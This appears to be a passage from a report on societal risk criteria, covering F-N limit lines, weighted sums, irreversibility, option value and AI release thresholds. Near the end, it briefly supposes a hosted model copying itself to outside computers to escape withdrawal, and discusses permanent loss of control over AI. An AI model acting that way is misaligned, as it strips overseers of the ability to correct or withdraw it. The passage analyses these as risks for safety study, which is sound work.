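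A person can accept all these estimates and still believe that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 separate deaths, even when the further harm is the same. That belief does require a weight on top of expected harm. Estimates cannot disprove it, but most of the preference studies suggest that the public does not share it. Its defenders also have to accept that regulators who act on it will sometimes save fewer lives. If the severity estimate already includes harms such as lost trust or a ruined town, defenders cannot cite those harms again to justify an exponent.

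## Do limit lines and weighted sums give consistent judgments?

Regulators who want to give large accidents extra weight can compare a plant's F-N curve with a steep limit line, F = C/N^α, or they can limit the weighted sum of frequency times N^α over all accidents. If a plant can have only one kind of accident, the two rules are the same, because both require that accident's frequency times N^α to be at most C. But most plants can have accidents of several sizes, and then the rules can disagree. Each rule can also give strange results, even when α is 1 and large accidents get no extra weight.

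### Only one point on the curve matters

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Both problems arise because a curve passes only if it stays on or below the line everywhere, so the verdict depends entirely on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line.

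Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use a score to compare a system's F-N curve with the limit line. At every N, the analyst divides the curve's frequency by the frequency the line allows, and the largest ratio is the score. A system that scores 1 just passes, and one that scores 2 would pass only if the regulator made the line twice as high.

The four-scenario chemical plant that we compared with the line F = 0.02/N has ratios of 0.7 at one death, 0.6 at three, 0.5 at ten and 1 at 100. Its score is therefore 1, and the toxic cloud alone determines it. If the operator prevented every hose leak, fire and explosion, expected deaths would fall from 0.047 to 0.02 a year, but the score would still be 1. It would also still be 1 if the operator's carelessness made hose leaks 60% more frequent.

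Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* how much risk the score can miss. A plant that has only one kind of accident and lies on the line F = 0.01/N has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the accident kills one person or 100. A plant whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has 0.075 expected deaths a year, the same figure we calculated for HSE's line. Both plants just pass, although the second is expected to kill 7.5 times as many people.

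A plant can even fail while a much more dangerous one passes. Suppose a plant's only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00012 a year. The plant exceeds Høj's line by 20% and fails, with 0.012 expected deaths a year. A plant whose accident frequencies follow the line passes, with about six times as many expected deaths. Someone averse to large accidents should also reject this result, because the passing plant is about 17 times as bad as the failing one if each accident counts as the square of its deaths.

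### Two systems at the limit, judged together

Evans and Verlander's charge of inconsistency rests on a simple requirement. If two systems are each exactly at their limit, then both together should be exactly at their combined limit. Evans and Høj give a counterexample, with a limit of F = 1/N for each system and 2/N for the two together:

| | Accidents a year | F(10) | F(100) | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
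| System 1 | 0.1 with 10 deaths | 0.1 | 0 | 1/N | 1 |
| System 2 | 0.01 with 100 deaths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/N | 1 |
| Both together | 0.1 with 10 deaths, 0.01 with 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2/N | 0.55 |

At ten deaths, the combined frequency is 0.11 and the limit is 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths, the ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The score is therefore 0.55, much lower than when the systems were plotted separately, although neither system has become safer. System 1 never kills 100 people, so its allowance for accidents of that size is unused, and combining the systems makes that allowance available to System 2.

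If accidents in both systems become 80% more frequent, each system fails with a score of 1.8, but the two together pass with a score of 0.99.

The problem also arises without adding the limits. Jongejan mentions another of Evans and Verlander's examples, in which two airlines redistribute their activities. Suppose one airline flies only small planes and has the accidents of System 1, while the other flies only large planes and has those of System 2. Each has a limit of 1/N and just meets it. Then they exchange half their planes. Each airline now has 0.05 accidents a year with 10 deaths and 0.005 with 100, so each scores 0.55, even though the same planes crash as often and kill as many people as before.

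Models A and B are an even clearer case. Each lies exactly on the line F = 10,000/N, but a company that deployed both under a combined limit of 20,000/N would score only 0.5.

Jongejan explains why it is difficult for a regulator to avoid these contradictions by drawing a better line. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100, and a decision-maker finds this risk just acceptable. A limit line that matches her judgment allows accidents with ten or more deaths at a frequency of 0.0101 per year. Now suppose the operator eliminates the larger accident. If the decision-maker counts every death equally, the yearly probability of a ten-death accident could rise to 0.011 and the plant would be no worse than before. If she squares the deaths in each accident, that probability could rise to 0.02. In both cases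 the old line is too strict at ten deaths. It would still be right only if she thought an accident with 100 deaths was no worse than one with 10. The correct height of the line at one point depends on the rest of the curve, but a regulator has to fix the line before seeing the curve.

### What counts as one activity

A regulator also has to decide what each limit applies to. Jongejan applies the Dutch transport criterion of 0.01/N² a year for each kilometre to two routes of 25 kilometres. On one, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the other, a single kilometre exceeds the limit by a factor of five and the risk is low everywhere else. If we suppose that "low" means a hundredth of the limit, we get:

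| | Evenly spread risk | One dangerous kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any kilometre | 1 | 5 |
| Verdict for each kilometre separately | All pass | One fails |
| Frequency of N or more deaths on the whole route | 0.25/N² | 0.052/N² |
| Score of the whole route against 25 times the limit | 1 | 0.21 |

The route with almost five times the total risk passes, and the safer route fails. From a national perspective, Jongejan prefers the route with one dangerous kilometre.

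People who live beside that kilometre may object that if the authorities judged only the whole route, the low risk in the countryside could offset a high risk in one town. Their objection concerns how the risk is distributed, which a limit on individual risk addresses more directly. Jongejan thinks that setting the same societal limit for every kilometre confuses efficiency with fairness.

Companies can exploit how a site is defined when every site has the same limit regardless of size. If one company owned Systems 1 and 2 under a single limit of 1/N, it would score 1.1 and fail. If it split into two legal entities, both would pass. Dutch law used to discourage this by counting each new company as a neighbour exposed to the other's individual risk, which would almost certainly have forced one of them to close. The government dropped that protection in 2004.

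The two errors go in opposite directions. If the limit grows in proportion to the activity, judging systems together can make the verdict more lenient but never stricter. Two systems that pass separately always pass together, and two that fail separately may also pass together. If every legal entity gets the same limit, splitting an activity among several entities makes the verdict more lenient.

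Jongejan suggests setting a limit for the whole country and dividing it among the routes. For dangerous goods on Dutch roads, he draws a line of 1.5/N² that just touches the existing national curve. Ideally, each route's share would depend on the cost of reducing risk there, but this is hard to estimate, so he uses the quantity of goods, adjusted for how dangerous they are. European rules set a threshold of 200 tonnes for LPG and 25 tonnes for chlorine, so a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of LPG. In his hypothetical road network, the busiest route carries 36% of the adjusted total, so its limit is 0.54/N².

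Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour. It would set the same limit for a route through fields as for a route through a city if both carried the same goods. The method also doesn't solve the problem of units. Jongejan had to decide whether a national limit should cover one substance or all of them, and one means of transport or all of them. He chose a limit for all substances carried by road because he assumes that public concern is most closely related to a single means of transport. An AI developer that set such a limit would similarly have to decide whether it should cover a single model, a product or everything the company deploys.

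Dam regulators must decide which events to add together. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper on dam safety, most jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk information use F-N charts, but the US Bureau of Reclamation chose f-N charts, which do not accumulate frequencies in the same way. The paper gives two examples of how this choice affects the evaluation.

### A weighted sum adds up

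Evans and Verlander recommend that regulators minimise the average harm from accidents, and a weighted sum is one way to measure it. Each accident adds its frequency times N^α to the sum, whatever other accidents the system can have. With α = 1, Systems 1 and 2 each have a sum of 1, and together they have 2. With α = 1.4, their sums are 2.5 and 6.3, and together they have 8.8. The operator now gets credit for preventing hose leaks, and the plant that follows Høj's line up to 1,000 deaths has a higher sum than the plant with a single accident.

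However, whether an activity passes a limit on the weighted sum depends on what counts as one activity. Suppose the regulator uses an exponent of 1.4 and allows each of the two airlines a sum of up to 5. Before they exchange planes, the airline with large planes has a sum of 6.3 and fails. After the exchange, each airline has 4.4, so both pass. The regulator can avoid this by limiting their combined total, which stays at 8.8, or by using the sum to compare safety measures instead of companies.

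If the exponent is above 1, the result also depends on what counts as one accident. For example, a tank might explode and kill 50 people, and its debris might set off a tank next door, which kills another 50. With an exponent of 2, the total is 10,000 if we treat this as one accident and 5,000 if we treat it as two. HSE's worry about developers splitting a housing project into small applications was a version of this problem. Only an exponent of 1 gives the same total however we divide the deaths.

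### What the exponent expresses

Jongejan's warning against reading α as a degree of risk aversion rests on a derivation that the mathematician Tim Bedford presented in 2005. Bedford starts from the number of accidents of each size in a year, instead of the total number of deaths. For each size, the decision-maker has a separate scale for how bad it would be to have one such accident in a year, or two, or three. The expected disutility is the sum of the values on all these scales, each multiplied by the probability of that number of accidents of that size.

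If accidents of each size are independent and very rare, years with two of the same size contribute almost nothing. For accidents with N deaths, all that remains is their frequency times the badness of a single one:

expected disutility ≈ Σ (frequency of accidents with N deaths × badness of one such accident)

We get the weighted sum if we set the badness of an accident with N deaths to N^α. The exponent α determines how much worse a large accident is than a small one. A risk-averse person would also care whether two accidents in a year are more than twice as bad as one, but the formula doesn't account for this.

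Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, therefore calls the usual measure "risk neutral, disaster averse". He also shows that it does not respond to uncertainty about frequencies. If experts think an accident's frequency is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019 a year, the weighted sum is the same as for a known frequency of 0.01, whatever the value of α. Bedford proposes a measure that does respond to such uncertainty, with one parameter for aversion to disasters and another for aversion to risk. Under the usual measure, an auditor who chose a larger α would still not account for uncertainty about the rate of misbehaviour.

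The derivation assumes that people judge accidents of each size separately. Jongejan doubts this, because someone's view of accidents with ten deaths probably also depends on how many smaller accidents there are.

### When the sum has no finite value

The weighted sum can be infinite, a weakness that limit lines avoid. Jongejan writes it as an integral over accidents of every size, with no maximum. If the F-N curve follows F = C/N^k and we treat N as continuous, the frequency of accidents near size N is proportional to 1/N^(k+1). Multiplying by N^α gives N^(α−k−1), and the integral of this is finite only if α is smaller than k. Otherwise, the sum grows without limit as we include larger accidents.

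Take k = 1.2 and α = 1.5. If we count only accidents with up to M deaths, the weighted sum is

4C × (M^0.3 − 1)

and we can compare this with expected deaths on the same curve:

| Largest accident counted (M) | Expected deaths a year (α = 1) | Weighted sum (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 C | 12 C |
| 1,000 | 4.5 C | 28 C |
| 10,000 | 5.0 C | 59 C |
| 100,000 | 5.4 C | 122 C |
| 1 million | 5.6 C | 248 C |
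| No maximum | 6 C | No finite value |

Expected deaths change little once M exceeds 10,000, but the weighted sum roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in M. Two analysts who agree about every observed accident can therefore get very different weighted sums because they assume different maximums.

On a curve with k = 1, even expected deaths have no upper bound, as we saw with the neutral limit line. But each tenfold increase in M adds the same amount to expected deaths and an ever larger amount to the weighted sum.

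In practice the number of deaths always has a maximum, because a toxic cloud can only kill the people it reaches. HSE's screening tool required the assessor to enter this number. For a curve on the line F = 0.01/N, raising the maximum from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths multiplies the weighted sum by about two and a half when α is 1.4. But analysts usually know least about the largest accidents. O'Donnell lists this as a disadvantage of weighted sums, because the more uncertain estimates for these accidents make the sums less accurate.

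Høj converts the further harm implied by an exponent into money, valuing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, an exponent of 3 implies further harm worth 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times his figure for the world's yearly output.

A limit line depends much less on the assumed maximum than a weighted sum does, because the regulator checks each size of accident separately. Assuming that an accident could kill a million people makes hardly any difference to whether the plant passes at ten deaths. But checking each size separately also means ignoring how the risks at different sizes add up, which Evans and Verlander objected to.

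### Limits as practical screens

Defenders of limit lines can accept much of this criticism, because regulators rarely use the lines alone. Jongejan doubts that anyone will find a sound link between F-N limits and expected utility, but still thinks the limits can be useful for roughly balancing risks against other interests. In his comparison for HSE, O'Donnell saw no significant disadvantages in F-N curves. He noted the objection that they are poor decision tools and cited a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst that had considered it.

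O'Donnell described a use that depends less on the exact position of the line. Three comparison lines would divide the graph into four bands, and the curve's position would initially guide HSE's advice on new housing near a hazardous site. If the curve was far above the top line, HSE would firmly advise against building. The curve would also show whether small or large accidents caused most of the expected deaths, and so where planners could reduce the risk. In its ALARP guidance, HSE also used societal risk to decide how closely inspectors should look. One condition for accepting good practice as sufficient was that the societal risk was broadly acceptable, which inspectors could check with either a weighted sum or a simplified F-N curve.

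The duty to keep risks ALARP also corrects some of the errors that come from using the limit line. At the chemical plant, preventing hose leaks doesn't change the score, but it would save 0.01 lives a year, or 0.25 over 25 years. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million for each death prevented, this is worth about £410,000. The operator would have to be willing to pay at least that much to prevent the leaks, even though the plant already passes.

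The correction is incomplete, however, because HSE told inspectors to demand a higher proportion factor the closer a site was to the upper limit. Suppose a site at the limit consists of two identical plants, and its owner splits them into separate companies. Each then scores 0.5, and an inspector might demand less spending from both, although the neighbours are in as much danger as before.

This defence also assumes that someone will examine the cases that pass. If a regulator issues a permit as soon as the curve is below the line, or ranks competing projects by their scores, nothing corrects the errors that Evans and Verlander identified. An AI developer that released every model below a limit line, with no further duty to reduce the risk, would also leave those errors uncorrected.

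## Irreversible harm, precaution and the value of waiting

F-N limits and weighted sums do not account for whether the harm from an accident can be reversed. Many people think irreversible harm calls for extra caution. Part of that caution follows from minimizing expected harm in the ordinary way, as long as the decision-maker can still learn something before committing.

### Lasting harm and lasting decisions

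Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from how severe it is. Every death is irreversible, so both chemical plants in the first section cause irreversible harm, and the same amount of it on average. Most financial losses, even large ones, are reversible. If a model's error costs a bank £50 million, an insurer can reimburse the bank, although someone still bears the loss.

A harm is irreversible, in a useful sense, if nobody can undo it without unacceptable expense or sacrifice, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Taken literally, the word covers everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs in one direction, a person who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The same is true of users who lose an afternoon's work to model A. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option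 value" arguments*, a forum post, distinguishes how far an effect would fade by itself from how far people could reverse it if they tried.

Sunstein thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility have two different ideas in mind. One is that staying flexible is valuable while information is missing. The other is that some losses differ in kind from what we might receive in exchange. For example, no number of new parks replaces an extinct species, even though the species is not infinitely valuable. The first idea supports spending more on precautions, and we can calculate how much. The second is a reason to be wary of putting every harm on one scale, as the example of models A and B does, but it doesn't determine how much precaution to take.

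Decisions can also be irreversible, whether or not any harm they cause is. The clearest case in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once other people have copies, the developer can't recall them. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers instead can normally withdraw it.

| | People can repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
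| The developer can withdraw the model | A hosted model overcharges customers | A hosted model gives a patient fatal advice |
| The developer cannot withdraw the model | Criminals use a published model for card fraud | Criminals use a published model to kill someone |

### Publish, wait or host

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, working separately in the same year, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, while leaving the land wild keeps the option to build later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, the case for waiting is stronger than today's average estimates suggest. Economists call this extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible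 commitment.

Suppose a new AI model would bring benefits of 10 units in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it has a fault that would cause a loss of 150 units in the second period if the model were still in circulation. The developer finds out at the end of the first period whether the fault exists.

If the developer publishes the weights now, it gets 10 in both periods but risks the loss, so the expected value is 20 − (0.1 × 150) = 5. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first period and publishes in the second only if the model is safe, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it hosts the model, it gets 10 in the first period and keeps hosting in the second only if the model is safe, so the expected value is 10 + 9 = 19.

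If the developer will learn nothing, a model released in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. A developer that waited would therefore never release it, so waiting is worth 0. A host would take the model down after the first period and keep the 10.

| | The developer learns the truth | The developer learns nothing | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 5 | 5 | 0 |
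| Wait | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Host the model | 19 | 10 | 9 |

The information is worth 9 to a developer that can still act on it, but nothing to one that has already published. A developer that overlooked this would publish, since 5 is more than 0.

The loss of 150 is weighted only by its probability in these figures. It could even be a financial loss that insurers later compensate. A risk-neutral developer, who cares only about averages, still has reason to delay, but only when the decision can't be reversed. Jongejan draws the same conclusion from a similar decision tree, and adds that "erring on the safe side" therefore need not reflect risk aversion.

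The example also shows how much flexibility is worth. If the developer cannot host the model, its best option is to wait, which is worth 9. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 for the ability to host the model and withdraw it. Sunstein calls such a payment an "irreversibility premium".

Irreversibility doesn't always justify delay. If the probability of the fault is p, publishing is worth 20 − 150p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so publishing is better if p is below about 7%. A developer that ignored learning would publish if p were below about 13%, so accounting for learning changes the decision only between 7% and 13%. Hosting is never worse than publishing in this example because both are assumed to bring the same benefits. Publishing might be better if outside researchers could do much more with the weights, but it would have to bring more than 17 units a period, compared with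 10 for hosting.

### How much the developer can learn

The developer in the example gets a perfect answer. Suppose instead that its tests would reveal only half of all dangerous faults and never raise a false alarm. There is then a 5% chance that it finds a fault and keeps the model back. Otherwise it releases a model that may still be dangerous, and waiting is worth

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 150) = 2

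That is less than the 5 from publishing immediately. Waiting would be better only if the tests revealed more than about 71% of faults. A developer that pauses a release for safety therefore needs some idea of what it will learn during the pause.

The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If a model's faults show up only when people use it, a developer that waits learns nothing about them. Waiting is then worth 0, while hosting is still worth 19. This favours a limited release over no release, provided the limited release really is reversible.

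Arrow and Fisher's result is also less certain when the decision is not all or nothing, as when a developer can choose how many people get access. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about waiting need changing when there is a range of possible levels of development. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the prospect of better information can make the best choice today either more or less cautious, depending on the shape of the benefits and losses.

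Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich took this further in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), which examines how much people should consume now of something that may cause damage later. Expecting to learn more gives people a reason to hold back, but it also means they can expect to make better choices later, so they have less need to hold back as a safeguard. For a common type of utility function, the prospect of learning justifies more caution today only if relative risk aversion is below 1. At exactly 1, a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and economists often assume that risk aversion is higher than this. When consumption also does irreversible damage, the case for restraint is stronger, but irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much people should consume now.

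Finally, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Sunstein argues that because greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, "act, then learn" may be a better climate policy than "wait and learn". But a government that acts may spend heavily on equipment that has only one use, and it can't recover that money if warming turns out to be mild. If a developer holds back a model for medical research, patients may die whom the model could have helped save, so the 10 units given up in the first period can be as irreversible a loss as anything the model might destroy.

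### Versions of the precautionary principle

Laws and treaties usually deal with irreversible harm through the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not specify how much they should spend. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions like this one sensible.

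He objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may do anything that could cause serious harm. Regulation and inaction can also cause harm, so a strong version taken literally forbids every option. For example, if a regulator bans a new drug because of possible side effects, some patients may die of the disease it would have treated. Jongejan points out that if people refused to accept any probability of harm, millions would have to leave the low-lying parts of the Netherlands for higher ground, where they might face other dangers.

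Other versions fall between these extremes and shift the burden of proof. Under the European Union's rules on chemicals, companies must show that a new substance is safe enough before they sell it. The European Commission's general position, set out in 2000, is that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as the science improves. Jongejan finds this hard to disagree with but of little help in a real decision. The European Community used the precautionary principle to defend its ban on North American beef from cattle treated with hormones, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against it.

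HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when two conditions are both met. First, there must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. Second, the uncertainty must be too great for assessors to evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue an ordinary risk assessment. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof that there is no risk, but it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence of this.

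When the conditions hold, HSE's assessors construct credible scenarios, moving from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one as uncertainty increases. For instance, if a chemical might cause cancer, they can assume that it does and regulate it accordingly. HSE says it may consider only the consequences when they are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain. It demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations.

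This preference for looking at consequences also affects which designs HSE will accept. HSE would not license a reactor of the type that exploded at Chernobyl. In that design, if cooling water turns to steam, the nuclear reaction can speed up, which produces more heat and more steam. Good operators and alarms make a runaway reaction less likely, but HSE wants designers to remove the hazard where they can before relying on such controls.

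In the AI model example, an assessor who followed the method for chemicals would assume that the fault exists, so publishing would be worth 20 − 150 = −130 instead of 5. That can be a reasonable basis for a decision when nobody can defend the 10% figure. But −130 is not an estimate of expected value, and an auditor who reported it as one would risk having the same caution counted twice.

### Jongejan's objections

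Jongejan objects to the common use of the precautionary principle as a general bias towards safety, because regulators can make two kinds of mistake, allowing something harmful and forbidding something harmless, and both cause losses. He accepts the bias only where the harm is irreversible and there is a prospect of learning, as in Arrow and Fisher's analysis. In other cases, he would compare the losses from the two mistakes.

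He also objects to choosing a policy based only on the features of the risk. Europeans can keep out genetically modified crops while other food is plentiful, but they would probably reconsider in a famine, even though the crops would be no safer. The alternatives can also be dangerous. He cites a Dutch advisory council's view that strict rules for fireworks plants after the Enschede explosion may have reduced public safety, because companies transported more fireworks and stored some in trucks.

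HSE's procedure answers the second objection reasonably well, since it compares the costs and benefits of the available options and considers a ban where the benefits can't justify the risk. The reply to the first objection is partly political. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for special precautions against worst cases because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay without justification when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits much later, and regulators sometimes have to act without knowing the probabilities.

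His first two grounds are reasons to correct for predictable mistakes. An auditor who calculates expected harm properly has already corrected for the first, and the second concerns the people who act on the auditor's verdict. Only the third could justify a rule other than expected harm, because expected harm can't be calculated without probabilities.

### When to look only at the worst case

One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcomes are −130 for publishing, 0 for waiting and 10 for hosting, so maximin favours hosting. If hosting were impossible, maximin would favour waiting, even if the developer learned nothing by waiting and the chance of a fault were one in a billion.

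The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 how badly maximin works as a general rule. In his example, someone with a dull job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires them to keep the dull job.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable information about probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner adds that they should consider only realistic threats, because otherwise anyone could block any activity by inventing a disaster.

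Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet these conditions, since airlines' safety records are well known and the job matters a great deal. The AI developer in the example doesn't meet them either, because the developer knows that the probability is 10%. If that figure were a pure guess, whether the developer met the conditions might depend on what the model is for. People could give up a slightly better chatbot without much regret, but not a model that might find a cure for a common cancer.

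Gardiner's conditions make the rule much more plausible but also much narrower. When people care little about the gains, they lose little by being cautious, and calculating expected harm would often lead to the same choice. Deciding which threats are realistic also takes a rough judgment of probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule is most useful where assessors can say that a disaster is realistic but can't say whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million.

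### Weitzman's extreme tails

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to keep using expected harm even in such cases, and found that it could become infinite. His argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from the premise that we can learn little about extremes from a limited number of observations.

Suppose some quantity, such as warming, varies around a known average in a bell curve. If we also know how widely it varies, we can calculate the chance of an extreme value. If we have to estimate the spread from only ten observations, it may be larger than we think, and allowing for this makes extreme values far more likely:

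| Distance above the average, in standard deviations | Chance if the spread is known | Chance if it is estimated from ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 130 billion trillion | 1 in 1.3 million |

If harm doubles with each further standard deviation, expected harm is finite when the spread is known, because the probabilities fall faster than the harm grows. With an estimated spread, the harm eventually grows faster than the probabilities fall, and expected harm is infinite. Economists say that such a distribution has a fat tail. The weighted sum in the previous section also became infinite, but because of an exponent that the regulator had chosen, whereas the cause here is a lack of data combined with harm that has no upper limit.

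Weitzman concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how bad we assume the worst outcomes to be, which is what we know least about. He did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. Sunstein cites an earlier paper by Weitzman for the claim that including some risk of catastrophe dramatically changes what governments should do.

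William Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), replied that the infinite result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and people regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. People who saw it that way would give up almost everything they own to remove a minute chance of losing everything, and nobody behaves like that. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), pointed out that once we limit how bad an outcome can be, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify a stricter policy than a thin one. Society also faces possible catastrophes other than climate change, and it can't spend most of its income on each of them.

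These criticisms remove the infinity, but Weitzman's practical point still holds. Even with a limit on the harm, the answer can depend heavily on where the analyst sets that limit. An auditor with few observations of a model's worst behaviour faces the same problem and should state which worst-case assumption the verdict depends on.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, and a death toll is a poor measure of it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. On an F-N graph the two are almost the same point. Even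 squaring the number of deaths, as the Dutch criterion does, makes the larger war only 2% worse, so scale aversion can't account for the much greater difference Parfit saw.

His reason was that 80 million survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation from living. At about 130 million births a year, another 1,000 years would bring 130 billion people. Anyone who counts those lives can include them in the severity estimate, which already makes extinction much worse in terms of expected harm. People who think that we harm nobody by failing to bring them into existence will object to including them. That disagreement is about what severity should include, not about whether to give it extra weight.

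Permanent loss of control over AI systems would mean that people could no longer change what the systems do, even after discovering that it is bad for them. This could happen without killing anyone. Suppose a society makes a mistake that does 1 unit of harm a year. The total harm is 10 units if the society corrects the mistake after ten years, but 1,000 units if nobody can correct it for 1,000 years. Losing control therefore makes other mistakes more harmful, including mistakes that nobody has made yet. In the two-period example, learning was worth 9 to a developer that could still act. People who had lost control would forgo that kind of benefit in every later decision.

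Accident regulation has relied on correcting the rules after something goes wrong. The British government began licensing adventure companies after the deaths in Lyme Bay, and the Dutch authorities surveyed their filling stations after the explosion in Enschede. A regulator could not tighten its rules after an accident that ended its power to make them. People would have to set the right limit for such an accident in advance, without records like those HSE used to draw its curves for railways and roads.

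A society that survives and stays in control can still decide later what it wants, which is why *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions arguments for reducing existential risk as one use of the idea. The argument does not always favour delay, because holding back a technology that could prevent a pandemic that might end civilisation also puts the future at risk.

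A smaller version of the same loss can affect a single release. Hosting is worth 19 in the example only because the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose there is a probability r that the model prevents this, for instance by copying itself to outside computers. Hosting is then worth 19 − 14r. If the model always escaped, hosting would be worth 5, the same as publishing the weights. An escape attempt that damages nothing can therefore still add a lot to expected harm, and the auditor needs no special weight to say so. (A stricter rule would veto such acts whatever their expected harm.)

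Expected loss is hard to estimate when the severity is very large, as it is for extreme tails. Suppose an analyst values the human future at 1,000 trillion lives. If a fault has a one in a trillion chance of ending it, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and if the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is a million. No audit can tell those two probabilities apart, so the estimate would mainly reflect the analyst's guess. HSE's requirement of evidence or a plausible cause at least excludes threats that someone has merely imagined. An auditor could apply it by asking for the steps by which a particular behaviour might lead to a permanent loss of control, and testing whether the model can carry out each one.

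## How frontier AI developers and regulators judge severe risk now

AI developers mostly decide whether a model is too dangerous to release by testing what it can do. They seldom estimate how often it would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, the two estimates needed to draw an F-N curve for a chemical plant. Without them, it is hard to tell whether developers give extra weight to large or irreversible harms.

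### A proposal to start from risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly.

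"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) argues that risk thresholds are best in principle, because a dangerous capability causes harm only if someone has the motive and means to use it and society fails to stop them. But it also argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle whether a model should be released. It therefore recommends that companies state risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

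An example with made-up figures shows how this could work. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. A company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 5,000 to that. If all ten groups used the model, tripling each group's chance of success would reach this limit, so the company sets its capability threshold there. If tests suggest that a new model would make success ten times as likely, the company needs safeguards. Safeguards that stopped nine of the ten groups from getting help would reduce the added risk to about 1 in 11,000.

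A company that wanted to give large accidents extra weight would do so when setting its risk threshold. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, a neutral company would allow an added risk of 1 in 50,000, while one that followed the Dutch slope of −2 would allow 1 in 500,000. But if the company publishes only its capability threshold, outsiders can't tell which slope it used or whether it considered the weighting at all.

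Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying offers little guidance on large accidents, because the frequencies that regulators accept for 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Limits can also be based on risks that people already accept or on a comparison of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need a cost-benefit comparison, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits, but they describe making one as extremely difficult.

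They cite the Dutch nuclear limit as an example of regulators' aversion to large accidents, but they don't recommend an exponent. They suggest a safety margin that grows with how consequential and irreversible the harm is, so it would be larger for deaths than for injuries. Their reason is that estimates are uncertain. If an estimate is too low, a company accepts harm it would otherwise have prevented, and if that harm is permanent, correcting the estimate later cannot undo it. This resembles the argument about the value of waiting, except that their margin would apply even when the company has no prospect of learning more.

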